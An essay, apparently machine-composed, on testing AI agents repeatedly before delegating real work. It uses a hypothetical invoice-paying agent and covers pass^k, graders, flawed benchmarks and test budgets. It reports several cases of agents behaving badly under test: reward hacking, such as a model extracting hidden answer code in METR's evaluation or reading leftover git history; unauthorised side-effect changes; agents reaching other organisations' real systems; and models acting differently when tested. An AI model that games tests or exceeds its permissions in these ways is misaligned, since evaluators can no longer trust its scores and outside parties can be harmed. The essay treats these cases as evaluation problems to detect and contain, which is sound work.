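# Cheap repeated testing of AI agents before delegation, and its limits

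## How testing an agent differs from vetting a human supplier

An AI agent is a language model with a scaffold that lets it carry out a task over many steps. The scaffold is the surrounding software, which consists of the prompts, the tools, the memory and the loop that calls the model again after each action. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to act on, an agent can itself alter a database, send an email or move money. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used products. To count as an agent, a product had to work with little oversight, make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, have write access to a computer, and handle under-specified requests across related jobs.

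Delegation means giving an agent real work whose results take effect without a person redoing it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a conceptual paper from Google DeepMind, adds that whoever delegates also hands over authority and responsibility, and so must settle who answers for the outcome. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) points out that a single instruction can start a run that edits files, spends money and contacts outside services before the user sees any result. The user therefore has to check the agent before giving it the work.

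Before delegating work to an agent, an organisation can run the agent on trial work hundreds or thousands of times and count how often it succeeds. A task is one test job, a run is one attempt at it from a fixed starting state, and a grader is the rule, program or person that scores the run. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the scaffold together. It also explains that success depends on the state of the world at the end of the run. For example, if an agent reports that it has booked a flight, the grader should look for the reservation in the airline's database.

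A hypothetical wholesaler receives 4,000 supplier invoices a month and is considering an agent, sold by a software vendor, that opens each invoice, finds the matching purchase order and delivery record, and schedules the payment or passes the invoice to a clerk. One test task would be a single invoice with a copy of the ledger, the purchase orders and the supplier list as they stood on a certain morning. The grader could be a short program that compares the ledger after the run with the entry an experienced clerk would have made. Sending a correct invoice to a clerk wastes a few minutes, but money paid into a fraudster's account may be gone for good. Delegation begins when the agent's payments go out without a clerk repeating the match.

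### An agent that belongs to someone else

As is usual, the wholesaler does not own this agent and cannot look inside it. Of the 30 products in the index, 23 are fully closed, and most run on another company's model, chiefly from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. The agent that processes an invoice may therefore be the work of three companies: the model's developer, the vendor that wrote the scaffold, and the wholesaler that configured it. Staufer and colleagues describe one such business product, HubSpot's Breeze, as the joint work of the platform and the customer, neither of which can see everything the other contributed.

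Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google published in 2025 for passing work from one agent to another, assumes this opacity. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that the client sees nothing of the remote agent's tools, memory, model or plan. It gets a card describing the agent, an identifier for the task, and the task's status, such as working, completed or failed. Salesforce calls the card a "digital résumé", and like a résumé, it is a self-description. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol, holds that a client needs only a stable contract for assigning work and following the result. That is enough for exchanging messages, but it gives a buyer little basis for deciding whether to let the agent make payments.

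Vendors publish little that would fill the gap. Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 products and no information on third-party testing for 23. Nine reported scores on capability benchmarks. The search covered public documents up to the end of 2025, so a vendor may well show a large customer more in private. Even with a full safety report, the wholesaler would still have to use the agent's inputs and outputs to learn how it handles the wholesaler's own invoices.

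### How buyers vet people and firms

Buyers have long dealt with suppliers whose inner workings they cannot see. A wholesaler hiring an outside bookkeeping firm would call a few of the firm's clients, interview the people who would do the work, perhaps test them on a batch of old invoices, and start with a probation period during which it could withdraw. Later it might send in an auditor. Industrial psychologists have measured how well some of these methods predict the performance of individual employees, but not of firms.

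Their measure is validity, the correlation between people's scores on a selection method and their performance in the job. A validity of 0 means the score carries no information about performance, and 1 means it predicts performance perfectly. For two decades the standard figures came from a summary by Schmidt and Hunter (1998). Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) revised them in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* and concluded that the methods remain useful but that the correlations are "considerably lower than previously thought". The estimates below come from *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which compares them with the old ones.

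| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Low end of the 80% range across studies | Chance that the higher scorer of two is the better performer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 61% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 52% |

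The last column is converted from the 2022 estimates and was not calculated by the psychologists. If scores and performance follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the chance that the higher scorer of two randomly chosen people is also the better performer is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. Tossing a coin would pick the better performer 50 per cent of the time, so a work sample improves on chance by about eleven percentage points.

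The old figures were too high because earlier analysts overcorrected them. Employers tend to hire high scorers, and the narrower range of scores among the people hired weakens the correlation researchers observe, so the analysts scaled the observed values up. They took the scaling factor from studies that had followed applicants and applied it to every study. But about 80 per cent of the studies had tested people already in the job, whom the employer had mostly chosen by other means, and the narrowing in such studies is usually small. Oh, Le and Roth have objected that it can matter in those studies too. Sackett and colleagues accept this for cases where the earlier hiring method closely resembled the one under study and the employer took at most one applicant in ten, but they think it implausible that the typical study met those conditions.

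Results also vary widely around the averages. The 80 per cent range for structured interviews is 0.18 to 0.66, probably partly because some employers design their interviews more carefully than others. Combining six common predictors raises the figure to 0.61, which by the same conversion means picking the better of two candidates about 71 per cent of the time. The table has no figure for references or probation, two of the checks that buyers of services rely on most.

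Measures close to the particular job predict performance better than general measures of ability or personality. By analogy, the wholesaler should test its agent on invoices and give less weight to a public benchmark. But even a work sample, in which the candidate does a piece of the actual job, has a correlation of only 0.33 with job performance. One likely reason is the difference between maximum and typical performance. Sackett and colleagues cite research in which soldiers repaired a broken radio while an observer ticked off the steps. Most people will do their best for an hour under observation, but their average over a year depends on effort as well as skill. A related problem with agents is that a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

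These correlations are not directly comparable with an agent's pass rate. A validity measures how well a method ranks candidates, whereas a pass rate of 98 per cent is a frequency for one agent on one set of tasks. Putting the two on the same scale would require the trial scores and later live performance of many agents.

The problem with audits lies more in the auditor's position than in the method. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 code-of-conduct audits, which according to Human Rights Watch took place at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2006. They found that auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer, when the team had been to that supplier before, when its members had less experience or training, and when the team was all male. Part of this might be because suppliers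 that pay for their own audits are better run, but some auditors told Human Rights Watch that they had been under pressure to delete findings, or to pass on serious ones orally and leave them out of the report.

A two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat weakens the case for the innocent reading, at least for pollution. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who checked their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal standard when the true emissions were typically higher. When the researchers changed the arrangement to reward accuracy, the reports became more truthful.

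A vendor that designs, runs and publishes the tests of its own agent has the same conflict of interest as those plants, or a worse one, since it does not hire an outsider. But the buyer of an agent can run its own tests on its own invoices as often as it likes, which a buyer of bookkeeping services can rarely do.

### What a tester can do with an agent

The wholesaler can restore the mailbox, the ledger and the supplier list exactly as they were and give the agent the same invoice again. A human bookkeeper would remember the catch from the first time. However, earlier runs can leave information that the agent can use. Anthropic advises testers to start every run from a clean environment, and reports that in some of its internal tests Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the git history (the record of changes to files) from earlier runs. If the vendor hosts the agent, the wholesaler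 can wipe its own copy of the ledger but has to trust what the vendor says about the data its servers retain.

Resetting an agent to the same starting point doesn't guarantee the same result, because a language model's output varies between runs. An agent may pay the same invoice correctly nine times and wrongly the tenth. A tester would see only one of those ten attempts from a person, but sees all ten from the agent and can measure consistency as well as ability. The metric pass@k measures ability as the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, while pass^k measures consistency as the probability that all k succeed. A buyer of an invoice agent cares about pass^k, since nobody will pick the good attempt out of ten in live use.

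Copies of the agent can also run tests in parallel, without tiring or affecting real payments. Testing 500 old invoices ten times each takes 5,000 runs. A bookkeeper who spent five minutes on each run would need more than 400 hours and would become careless well before the end. The copies can finish as quickly as the vendor's usage limits allow.

The most useful way to find out why an agent fails is probably to change one detail and run it again. Suppose the wholesaler takes a genuine invoice and makes a second version in which the bank account differs by one digit from the one on file. It runs each version fifty times. If the agent passes the invoice to a clerk in 2 of the 50 unaltered runs and 3 of the 50 altered ones, the changed account number is making little or no difference to what it does, and the wholesaler has found a weakness that a fraudster could exploit. An interviewer can ask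 a bookkeeper what she would do about a changed account number, but can't observe her handling both versions under identical conditions.

All these runs sample the same agent. If it misreads credit notes, all its copies will tend to misread them at the same time. In a firm with ten bookkeepers, each has different weaknesses, and a colleague may catch the error. Buying a second agent to check the first does not necessarily restore that protection, because two vendors may well have built on the same model. Staufer and colleagues warn that reliance on a few model families creates potential single points of failure.

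### What a human supplier offers in return

One thing a bookkeeping firm offers that repeated testing of an agent can't provide is liability. If the firm pays a fraudster, the wholesaler can claim under the contract, and the firm's insurer may pay. Tomašev and colleagues write that existing frameworks for AI delegation lack satisfactory liability mechanisms, and they fear that responsibility will spread across the parties until nobody can tell who is at fault. This somewhat overstates the gap for the invoice agent, because its vendor is also a company that signs a contract. But that contract may not cover the loss. According to Staufer and colleagues, platforms for building agents often leave safeguards to the customer, so a vendor might respond to a claim by blaming the wholesaler's own settings.

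The firm's track record comes from real work, not staged assessments. Its clients have seen it handle the end of the financial year, missing delivery notes and disputes with suppliers. The firm chooses which clients will speak for it, but it has a reputation to lose with all of them. Its bookkeepers also leave and arrive one at a time, so a reference from last year describes much the same firm. By contrast, a vendor can replace the model behind an agent overnight and keep the product's name.

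The wholesaler can also ask a bookkeeper what she does when the delivery note and the invoice disagree, though unstructured interviews perform poorly, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on her answers. An agent will answer the same question fluently, but its account of its own abilities is weak evidence. Tomašev and colleagues cite research showing that current models are prone to overconfidence even when they are factually wrong. They also warn that an agent may be reluctant to challenge or reject a request, because of sycophancy and a bias towards following instructions. Agent2Agent has a state in which a task waits for further input from the client, so an agent can ask when something is missing. The wholesaler can test whether the agent does this by sending invoices with no purchase order number.

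Human suppliers have their own interests. A person who acts for another may withhold information or put their own aims first, as when suppliers bill for hours they did not work. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. Tomašev and colleagues say that most present-day agents arguably have no such hidden agenda, but that flaws in training can still make an agent act in ways its user did not intend.

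Checks on a human supplier predict performance rather poorly, but buyers accept this because contracts, insurance and reputation limit the damage if something goes wrong. The buyer of an agent can test it far more before delegating, but may recover less if it fails. The buyer therefore depends more on the test results still holding once the agent is at work.

### When a test result carries over to live work

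*Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for office and professional tasks, observes that an agent's measured performance depends jointly on the model, the tool interface, the environment and the procedure for verifying the work. Anthropic warns that automated tests can create false confidence when they do not match real usage. The wholesaler can apply its test result to next month's invoices if four conditions hold. It must have run enough tasks, enough times, that luck does not explain the score. The test invoices must resemble the live ones. The agent must behave the same way in the test as in use, and it must still be the agent that the wholesaler tested.

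Each condition corresponds to one part of the gap between the measured pass rate and the live one:

measured − live = (measured − A) + (A − B) + (B − C) + (C − live)

A is the rate the agent would reach over an unlimited number of tasks like those in the wholesaler's test. B is the rate it would reach on such tasks if nothing about them revealed that they were a test. C is the agent's rate on live invoices, using whatever version is running by then. The equation always holds because the intermediate terms cancel. It assumes that the grader's verdicts are correct, which a tester has to check separately.

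Suppose the wholesaler measures 98 per cent, while A is 97, B is 96, C is 92 and the live rate is 90. The largest loss, the four points between B and C, comes from the work itself. Perhaps the test invoices were tidy PDF files and the live ones include photographs of crumpled paper. The wholesaler planned for 80 mistakes in 4,000 invoices a month but gets 400.

The parts can also offset each other. If someone picked the test invoices for their difficulty, the live ones will be easier, so the agent could get worse after an update and still match its old score. A single before-and-after comparison would miss the decline. *DelegateEval* (2026), a method for evaluating platforms that offer personal service agents, examines whether agents keep giving verifiable results through later tasks, feedback and changes in their environment.

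Repeated testing changes only the first bracket. Ten times as many tasks and runs would bring the wholesaler's 98 per cent down towards 97 and make the estimate look very precise, but the other seven points of the gap would remain.

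## Building the trials and counting their cost

A pass rate is useful only if the test scores the agent's work correctly, and that depends mostly on preparation before the first run. The wholesaler has to choose the jobs, set the state each run starts from, supply the tools, and write down what counts as success and which actions are off limits. This takes skilled people hours, whereas a single run may cost less than a dollar.

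### From a job to a task

Anthropic recommends beginning with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. The wholesaler can look for these in its own files, such as a duplicate invoice that somebody paid, a credit note entered with the wrong sign, or a fraud attempt from two years ago. The test set also needs plenty of invoices that the agent should pay. If every test invoice were suspicious, an agent that sent everything to a clerk would get a perfect score.

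Anthropic considers a task good if two experts working separately would reach the same verdict on it. The wholesaler can have two clerks handle each invoice independently. If one would pay it and the other would query it, the company needs to either clarify its rule or drop the invoice from the test. When the clerks agree, their entry becomes the reference solution, a known correct result that the tester runs through the grader to confirm that it passes. Anthropic adds that when a leading model fails a task in all of a hundred runs, a broken task is a more likely explanation than an incapable model.

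Each run starts from a fresh copy of the wholesaler's records as they stood just before the clerk dealt with the invoice. If the copy includes the next day's ledger, the agent can look up the answer. The clock also has to be set to that time, since an invoice from March will look long overdue to an agent that reads today's date.

The agent should have the same tools in the test as in live work, and small faults in this setup can invalidate a score. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website that reports on 15 agents, describes its team's audit of the scaffold for GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant jobs. The agent had failed every task with an .xlsx spreadsheet because a software component was missing, which lowered its score. It also had access to a directory that stored the correct answers, which could have raised its score.

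An agent may also stop to ask a question when nobody is there to answer it. Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway*, tested agents that build scientific computing workflows, using a simulated user that replied from a script. Three times their software ended a run early because it did not recognise the agent's question. One of these runs, by Claude, scored 0.179 out of 1 on the automatic checks, and a rerun with the fault fixed scored 0.971.

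### Listing what the agent may change

Suppose the agent schedules the right payment but also changes the supplier's bank details to those on a forged invoice. A grader that checks only for the payment will pass the run, even though the next payment will go to the fraudster.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a way to catch this. For each task, the tester separately specifies the starting state, the goal, and the set A of changes that the user has authorised. After the run, a program extracts the set W of changes the agent made. The unauthorised changes are those in W but not in A, written W \ A. A run is clean if it reaches the goal and W \ A is empty. For an ordinary invoice, A might contain one payment of the right amount to the account on file and one change to the invoice's status.

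The paper applies this to 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, with one run per model and task. Of the runs that met the goal, 12.8 per cent also made unauthorised changes. This figure is raised by 45 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as a request to forward an email when two emails fit the description. The agent should ask for clarification in these tasks, so they have no goal to reach and every run counts as having met it. On the 156 clear tasks, the figure was 4.1 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.2 to 6.4. The clear tasks contained traps, so ordinary office work should produce fewer violations. The pass rate alone would still have been a poor guide to which model to buy, because GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 reached the goal in 88.1 and 87.6 per cent of runs but made unauthorised changes in 7.5 and 23.9 per cent.

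Anthropic advises against checking that an agent took particular steps in a particular order, because agents often find valid routes that the designer did not expect. A list of permitted changes is compatible with that advice, because the agent can read anything in any order and the grader checks only its changes. But the grader still needs a record of the run, since comparing the final ledger with the expected one would miss an email that the agent had sent to a supplier.

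### Programs, models and people as graders

A program can compare the amount, the account and the date with the reference solution. It is fast and cheap and returns the same result every time, but it can wrongly accept or reject answers that its author did not foresee. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research, Anthropic found that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42 to 95 per cent after Anthropic fixed this and other faults and moved the model to a less restrictive scaffold, so only part of the gain came from the grading.

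Programs can also pass work that they should fail. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, tests whether agents can fix real bugs in open-source software by running software tests on each fix. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that the software's maintainers would have rejected half of the fixes that passed.

A second language model can grade what a program can't, such as the invoice agent's note telling a clerk why it withheld a payment. The tester writes a rubric, and the grading model applies it to the record of the run. Its verdicts on the same record can vary, and they can be wrong. Anthropic suggests comparing them closely with those of human experts and letting the model answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information. Kirgis and colleagues would make this comparison on runs not used to write the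 rubric, since a rubric will naturally look good on the examples that shaped it. If the grading model comes from the same family as the agent, it may also overlook the same mistakes.

Thareja and colleagues used both methods, but did not run the finished workflows. A program checked whether the agent's code generated a workflow that the planning software accepted, and whether the workflow's steps had the right structure. GPT-5.6 scored qualities such as data handling from 0 to 5, quoting evidence for each score. That division seems sensible for invoices too. A program could check whether the money went to the right place, and a model could judge the explanation.

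Testers calibrate other graders against human graders, but people are slow and expensive, and they miss things. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and kept 500 that seemed sound as a new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. Less than two years later, it found that dozens of those 500 were faulty.

### Errors that more runs cannot remove

Suppose the wholesaler has 500 test invoices and the reference solution is wrong for ten of them. An agent that handles every invoice perfectly will score 98 per cent, however many times each invoice is run. More generally, if correct work is marked wrong on a share f of the tasks and the agent's true pass rate is p on every task, the measured rate approaches (1 − f)p as the number of runs grows. Since the wholesaler is trying to measure an error rate of about 2 per cent, its reference solutions have to be wrong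 much less often than that.

Published benchmarks have been far worse. In the airline part of τ-bench, an agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings and applies the airline's written policy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of its 50 tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24 the year before. Kirgis and colleagues counted 25 faulty tasks in a check they finished before learning of that earlier work. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had an error in the database or the grading.

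Removing the faulty tasks raised the average pass^5 (success in all five runs) of 13 models from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent. Exactly half of the tasks were faulty, so the average pass^5 on those was only about 1.6 per cent. Some of the rise was inevitable, because Kirgis and colleagues began their search with tasks that nearly every agent failed, and removing such tasks raises the average. They checked each candidate by hand, so the errors are probably real. But a search that starts from failures will not find tasks that agents pass when they should fail.

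OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified also started from failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports that the company took the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. OpenAI judged 59.4 per cent of them materially flawed. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, before counting any flaws in the 362 it did not audit. In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. One required a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description did not ask for. The repeated runs identified the problems that o3 did not solve reliably, but engineers had to read those problems to establish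 that the tests were often at fault.

OpenAI also found contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test problems or their solutions. It used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and each could reproduce, word for word, the original fix or details of the problem description for some tasks. Because contamination raises scores while faulty tests lower them, a simple adjustment can't correct the published figures. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed".

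The wholesaler's old invoices have never been public, so the model is unlikely to have been trained on them. Later models may be, once the wholesaler has sent the invoices to the vendor's servers for thousands of runs. The wholesaler should find out whether the vendor trains on customers' data, and keep some invoices back for later tests.

Even the scoring formula can be wrong. The Princeton team scores an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if the runs split evenly. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five gets 0.36. Four outside readers pointed out a mistake in an earlier version of the formula, which gave 0 to every task with mixed results, no matter how many runs there were.

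### Runs in which the agent cheats

In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. METR ran the model on its standard suite of software tasks and detected more cheating than it had seen from any public model on the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

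The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those runs. When METR counted them as failures, as it usually does, the time horizon was 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 40. When it discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because no runs remained for several of the long tasks that matter most to the calculation. When it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours, well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It based its view of the model's abilities on the general trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI.

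The effect on an ordinary pass rate is smaller but still matters. Suppose that in 1,000 runs the invoice agent does the work correctly 900 times, fails 40 times, and in the other 60 finds the expected answer in the test files and copies it. Its pass rate is 90 per cent if those 60 runs count as failures, 95.7 per cent (900 out of 940) if the tester drops them, and 96 per cent if they count as passes. A buyer should count them as failures, because next month's invoices won't come with an answer to copy and these runs are no evidence that the agent can do the job without one. The number of such runs is also worth reporting separately, as a sign of how the agent behaves when it finds a shortcut.

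All of this assumes that the tester notices the cheating. A copied answer and an honest one get the same score, so Kirgis and colleagues argue that testers must read the records of runs as well as the scores. Testers need a grading model to read thousands of long records, and critics object that this brings back the unreliability of model graders. Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting one specified behaviour in a record is much easier than carrying out the task. Writing the rules into the task also helps, since METR believes that the wording of instructions affects how often a model cheats.

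### Keeping the test away from real systems

An agent that can pay invoices could pay real ones by mistake during a test. The wholesaler needs a dummy payment service that records instructions without moving money, a mail server that delivers nothing outside the test, and passwords that work only on the copies. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents under test had reached the real systems of other organisations. The cost of testing therefore includes containment, even when the buyer has no reason to distrust its agent.

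Testers also need to protect their own equipment. During the study by Thareja and colleagues, a process started by an agent emptied a directory, deleting the testing software and 13 hours of results.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows what a stricter arrangement involves. The benchmark consists of 68 mathematical problems that were unsolved in August 2026, and a model must write its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The model and the checker run in separate sealed containers without network access. Since the model can't search the web, Epoch AI gives it an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

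This isolation does little harm to trials of mathematics, but it may do more to trials of office work. *SABER* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, simulates network services so that no real data can leak, and acknowledges that its sandboxes do not fully reproduce the permissions, company controls and long-running services of a production system. For the wholesaler, a dummy bank that accepts every payment immediately won't show what the agent does when the real bank times out halfway through a payment, unless somebody builds such faults into the dummy.

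### Whether testing is cheap

The price of a run depends mostly on how long the job is. Epoch AI allows each attempt at an Erdős problem up to $300 and 72 hours of working time. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 1 September 2026) puts the cost of one attempt at all 68 problems with GPT-6 Astra at roughly $20,000. The model solved two. Further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups brought the number to five and the total cost to over $220,000. Checking the proofs cost little by comparison, because a program did it. At $300 a run, the wholesaler's 5,000 runs would cost $1.5 million.

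Handling an invoice is a much shorter job, so people's time makes up a larger share of the cost of testing. The hypothetical budget below assumes that an engineer costs $100 an hour and a clerk $40, that the vendor charges 50 cents a run, and that its contract permits testing on this scale.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the systems, dummy bank and mail server | 120 engineer hours | $12,000 |
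| Grading program | 40 engineer hours | $4,000 |
| Writing 500 tasks | 15 minutes of a clerk's time each | $5,000 |
| Second clerk's independent answers | 6 minutes each | $2,000 |
| Reading the records of 300 runs | 10 minutes each | $2,000 |
| 5,000 runs | 50 cents each | $2,500 |
| **Total** | | **$27,500** |

The runs account for 9 per cent of the total. If the vendor charged $5 a run, the total would be $50,000 and the runs would account for half of it. Clerks who spend five minutes on each of 4,000 invoices cost the wholesaler about $13,300 a month, so the first round of testing costs roughly as much as two months of the work the agent might take over. That is reasonable for a decision that will affect every payment the company makes, but a firm with 200 invoices a month could hardly justify it.

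The estimate of engineering hours is the least certain figure, and it is more likely too low than too high. Thareja and colleagues recorded 82 defects in their infrastructure that could have changed a score. They traced 55 to the testing software or the grader, and 41 had at first looked like failures of the model. Two language models classified the defects, so the exact split is uncertain. Someone has to investigate each such defect before the scores can be trusted. Checking tasks is also laborious. OpenAI's original selection of SWE-bench Verified took about 5,100 expert reviews, and its audit of 138 problems took at least 828 more.

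A second round is much cheaper because the wholesaler already has its tasks, grader and dummy bank. Another 5,000 runs cost $2,500, plus $2,000 for reading records and whatever repairs the systems need. At these rates, each new task still costs $14 in clerks' time, as much as 28 more runs of an existing one.

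## How many tasks and how many runs

Whether a new task is worth as much as 28 more runs of an old one depends on where the uncertainty in the score comes from. Some comes from variation in the agent's results from run to run, and the rest from the choice of invoices, since a different 500 would have given a somewhat different score.

### Why the same agent gives different results

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and usually picks the next token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero the model always picks the token with the highest score, so the same input should in principle give the same output.

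In practice the output still varies. Computers round as they add, so a long sum comes out slightly differently when the order of addition changes. A server handles many customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects that order. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) credits He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, with identifying this as the main source of variation at temperature zero. Some models also send each token through only a few of their internal components, and *DiFR* (2025) explains that the choice can depend on which other requests the server is handling.

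These differences are tiny, and most have no effect. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a token changes only if the shift in probabilities exceeds the gap between the two leading candidates. But an agent may write thousands of tokens in one job, so some near-ties are likely. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe how a single changed token can alter the rest of the run. The scaffold turns the model's output into an action, and the result of that action becomes part of the model's next input. If the invoice agent searches for a supplier by name on one run and by account number on another, it may get different lists of purchase orders and take different steps afterward.

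Whoever operates the servers can remove the batch effect by making the calculation independent of batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab did this and got identical outputs from 1,000 runs of a small open model, but that its first version reduced throughput by about 61.5 per cent. The wholesaler can't make that change on a vendor's servers. Even if the vendor did, the agent's environment would still vary in live use. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the random draws won't keep a database row unchanged or prevent a connection from timing out.

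### Average success, pass@k and pass^k

Suppose a run of a certain task succeeds with probability p. Average success is the mean of p over all the tasks. If runs of the same task are independent, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

The tester works out each figure task by task and then averages over the tasks.

The tester doesn't know p exactly and has to estimate pass^k from c successes in n runs. The usual estimator is C(c,k)/C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. It gives the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. The simpler estimate, (c/n)^k, is too high on average. With eight successes in ten runs, 28 of the 45 possible pairs contain two successes, so the usual estimate of pass^2 is 62 per cent, whereas squaring 0.8 gives 64 per cent.

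This estimator is correct on average, but it needs at least k runs and is very unstable when k is close to n. For k = 8, ten successes in ten runs give an estimate of 100 per cent, while nine give only 20 per cent. An estimate of pass^8 from ten runs of one invoice is therefore almost useless, though the average over several hundred invoices can be quite good.

The two agents below have the same average success but differ greatly in consistency.

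| Agent | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 90% | over 99.9% | 43% |
| Always succeeds on 90% of tasks, never on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Each agent would make about 400 mistakes in the wholesaler's 4,000 invoices a month, because every live invoice goes through the agent once. But the second agent's mistakes all fall on the same kinds of invoice, while the first agent's could fall on any invoice. If the second agent fails on credit notes and foreign-currency invoices, the wholesaler can send those to a clerk and let the agent handle the rest. Telling the two agents apart requires a test with more than one run per task, and ten runs are easily enough.

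Real agents usually fall between these extremes. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a 2024 result in which GPT-4o succeeded on 61 per cent of single runs in the retail part of τ-bench, but succeeded in all eight runs on only 25 per cent of tasks. (The paper labels the second figure pass@8, but the correct term is pass^8.) If the model had had a 61 per cent chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded in all eight runs on only 2 per cent of them. A good part of its success must therefore have come from tasks it nearly always got right.

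### More tasks or more runs

The standard error of a measured pass rate is its typical distance from the rate the agent would reach over an unlimited number of similar tasks. Suppose the tester draws T tasks at random from a large pool and runs each one K times, and the agent passes a given task with probability p. The between-task variance, B, is the variance of p across tasks. The within-task variance, W, is the average of p(1 − p), which measures how much runs of the same task differ.

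Averaging the K runs of one task reduces the variance within that task to W/K. The average still varies by B, because the task is itself a random draw and may be easier or harder than most. The task averages therefore have a variance of B + W/K, and taking the mean of T independent tasks divides this by T:

variance of the measured rate = B/T + W/(TK).

Miller (2024) derives the same result in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. The standard error is the square root of this variance, and a 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate.

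Suppose an agent has an average success rate of 80 per cent, with B = 0.06 and W = 0.10. When runs can only pass or fail, B and W add up to the average times one minus the average, here 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. With 50 tasks run 100 times each, the variance is 0.06/50 + 0.10/5,000 = 0.00122, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. With 5,000 tasks run once each, the variance is 0.16/5,000 = 0.000032, which gives a standard error of about 0.6 points.

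| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 5.7 | 68.9–91.1% |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 3.7 | 72.7–87.3% |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 3.5 | 73.2–86.8% |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 1.2 | 77.7–82.3% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.6 | 78.9–81.1% |

Going from 10 to 100 runs per task on the same 50 tasks adds 4,500 runs and narrows the interval by less than one point overall. Even unlimited runs would leave the standard error at about 3.5 points. The wholesaler can use the extra runs to find which of the tested invoices the agent handles unreliably, estimate pass^k, and check whether changing one digit of a bank account number makes any difference. The extra runs provide no information about invoices outside the test.

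The comparison at 5,000 runs leaves out the cost of writing tasks. At $14 per task and 50 cents per run, testing 50 tasks 100 times each costs $3,200, while testing 5,000 tasks once each costs $72,500. For a fixed budget, the standard error is smallest when K = √[(cost of a task ÷ cost of a run) × (W ÷ B)]. Here that is √(28 × 0.10/0.06), or about seven runs per task. At seven runs per task, $3,200 pays for 182 tasks and gives a standard error of 2.0 points, compared with 3.5 for 50 tasks run 100 times each. K doesn't need to be exact, since ten runs per task are almost as efficient at these prices. The wholesaler doesn't know B and W in advance, but could estimate them roughly from a pilot with 50 invoices run five times each.

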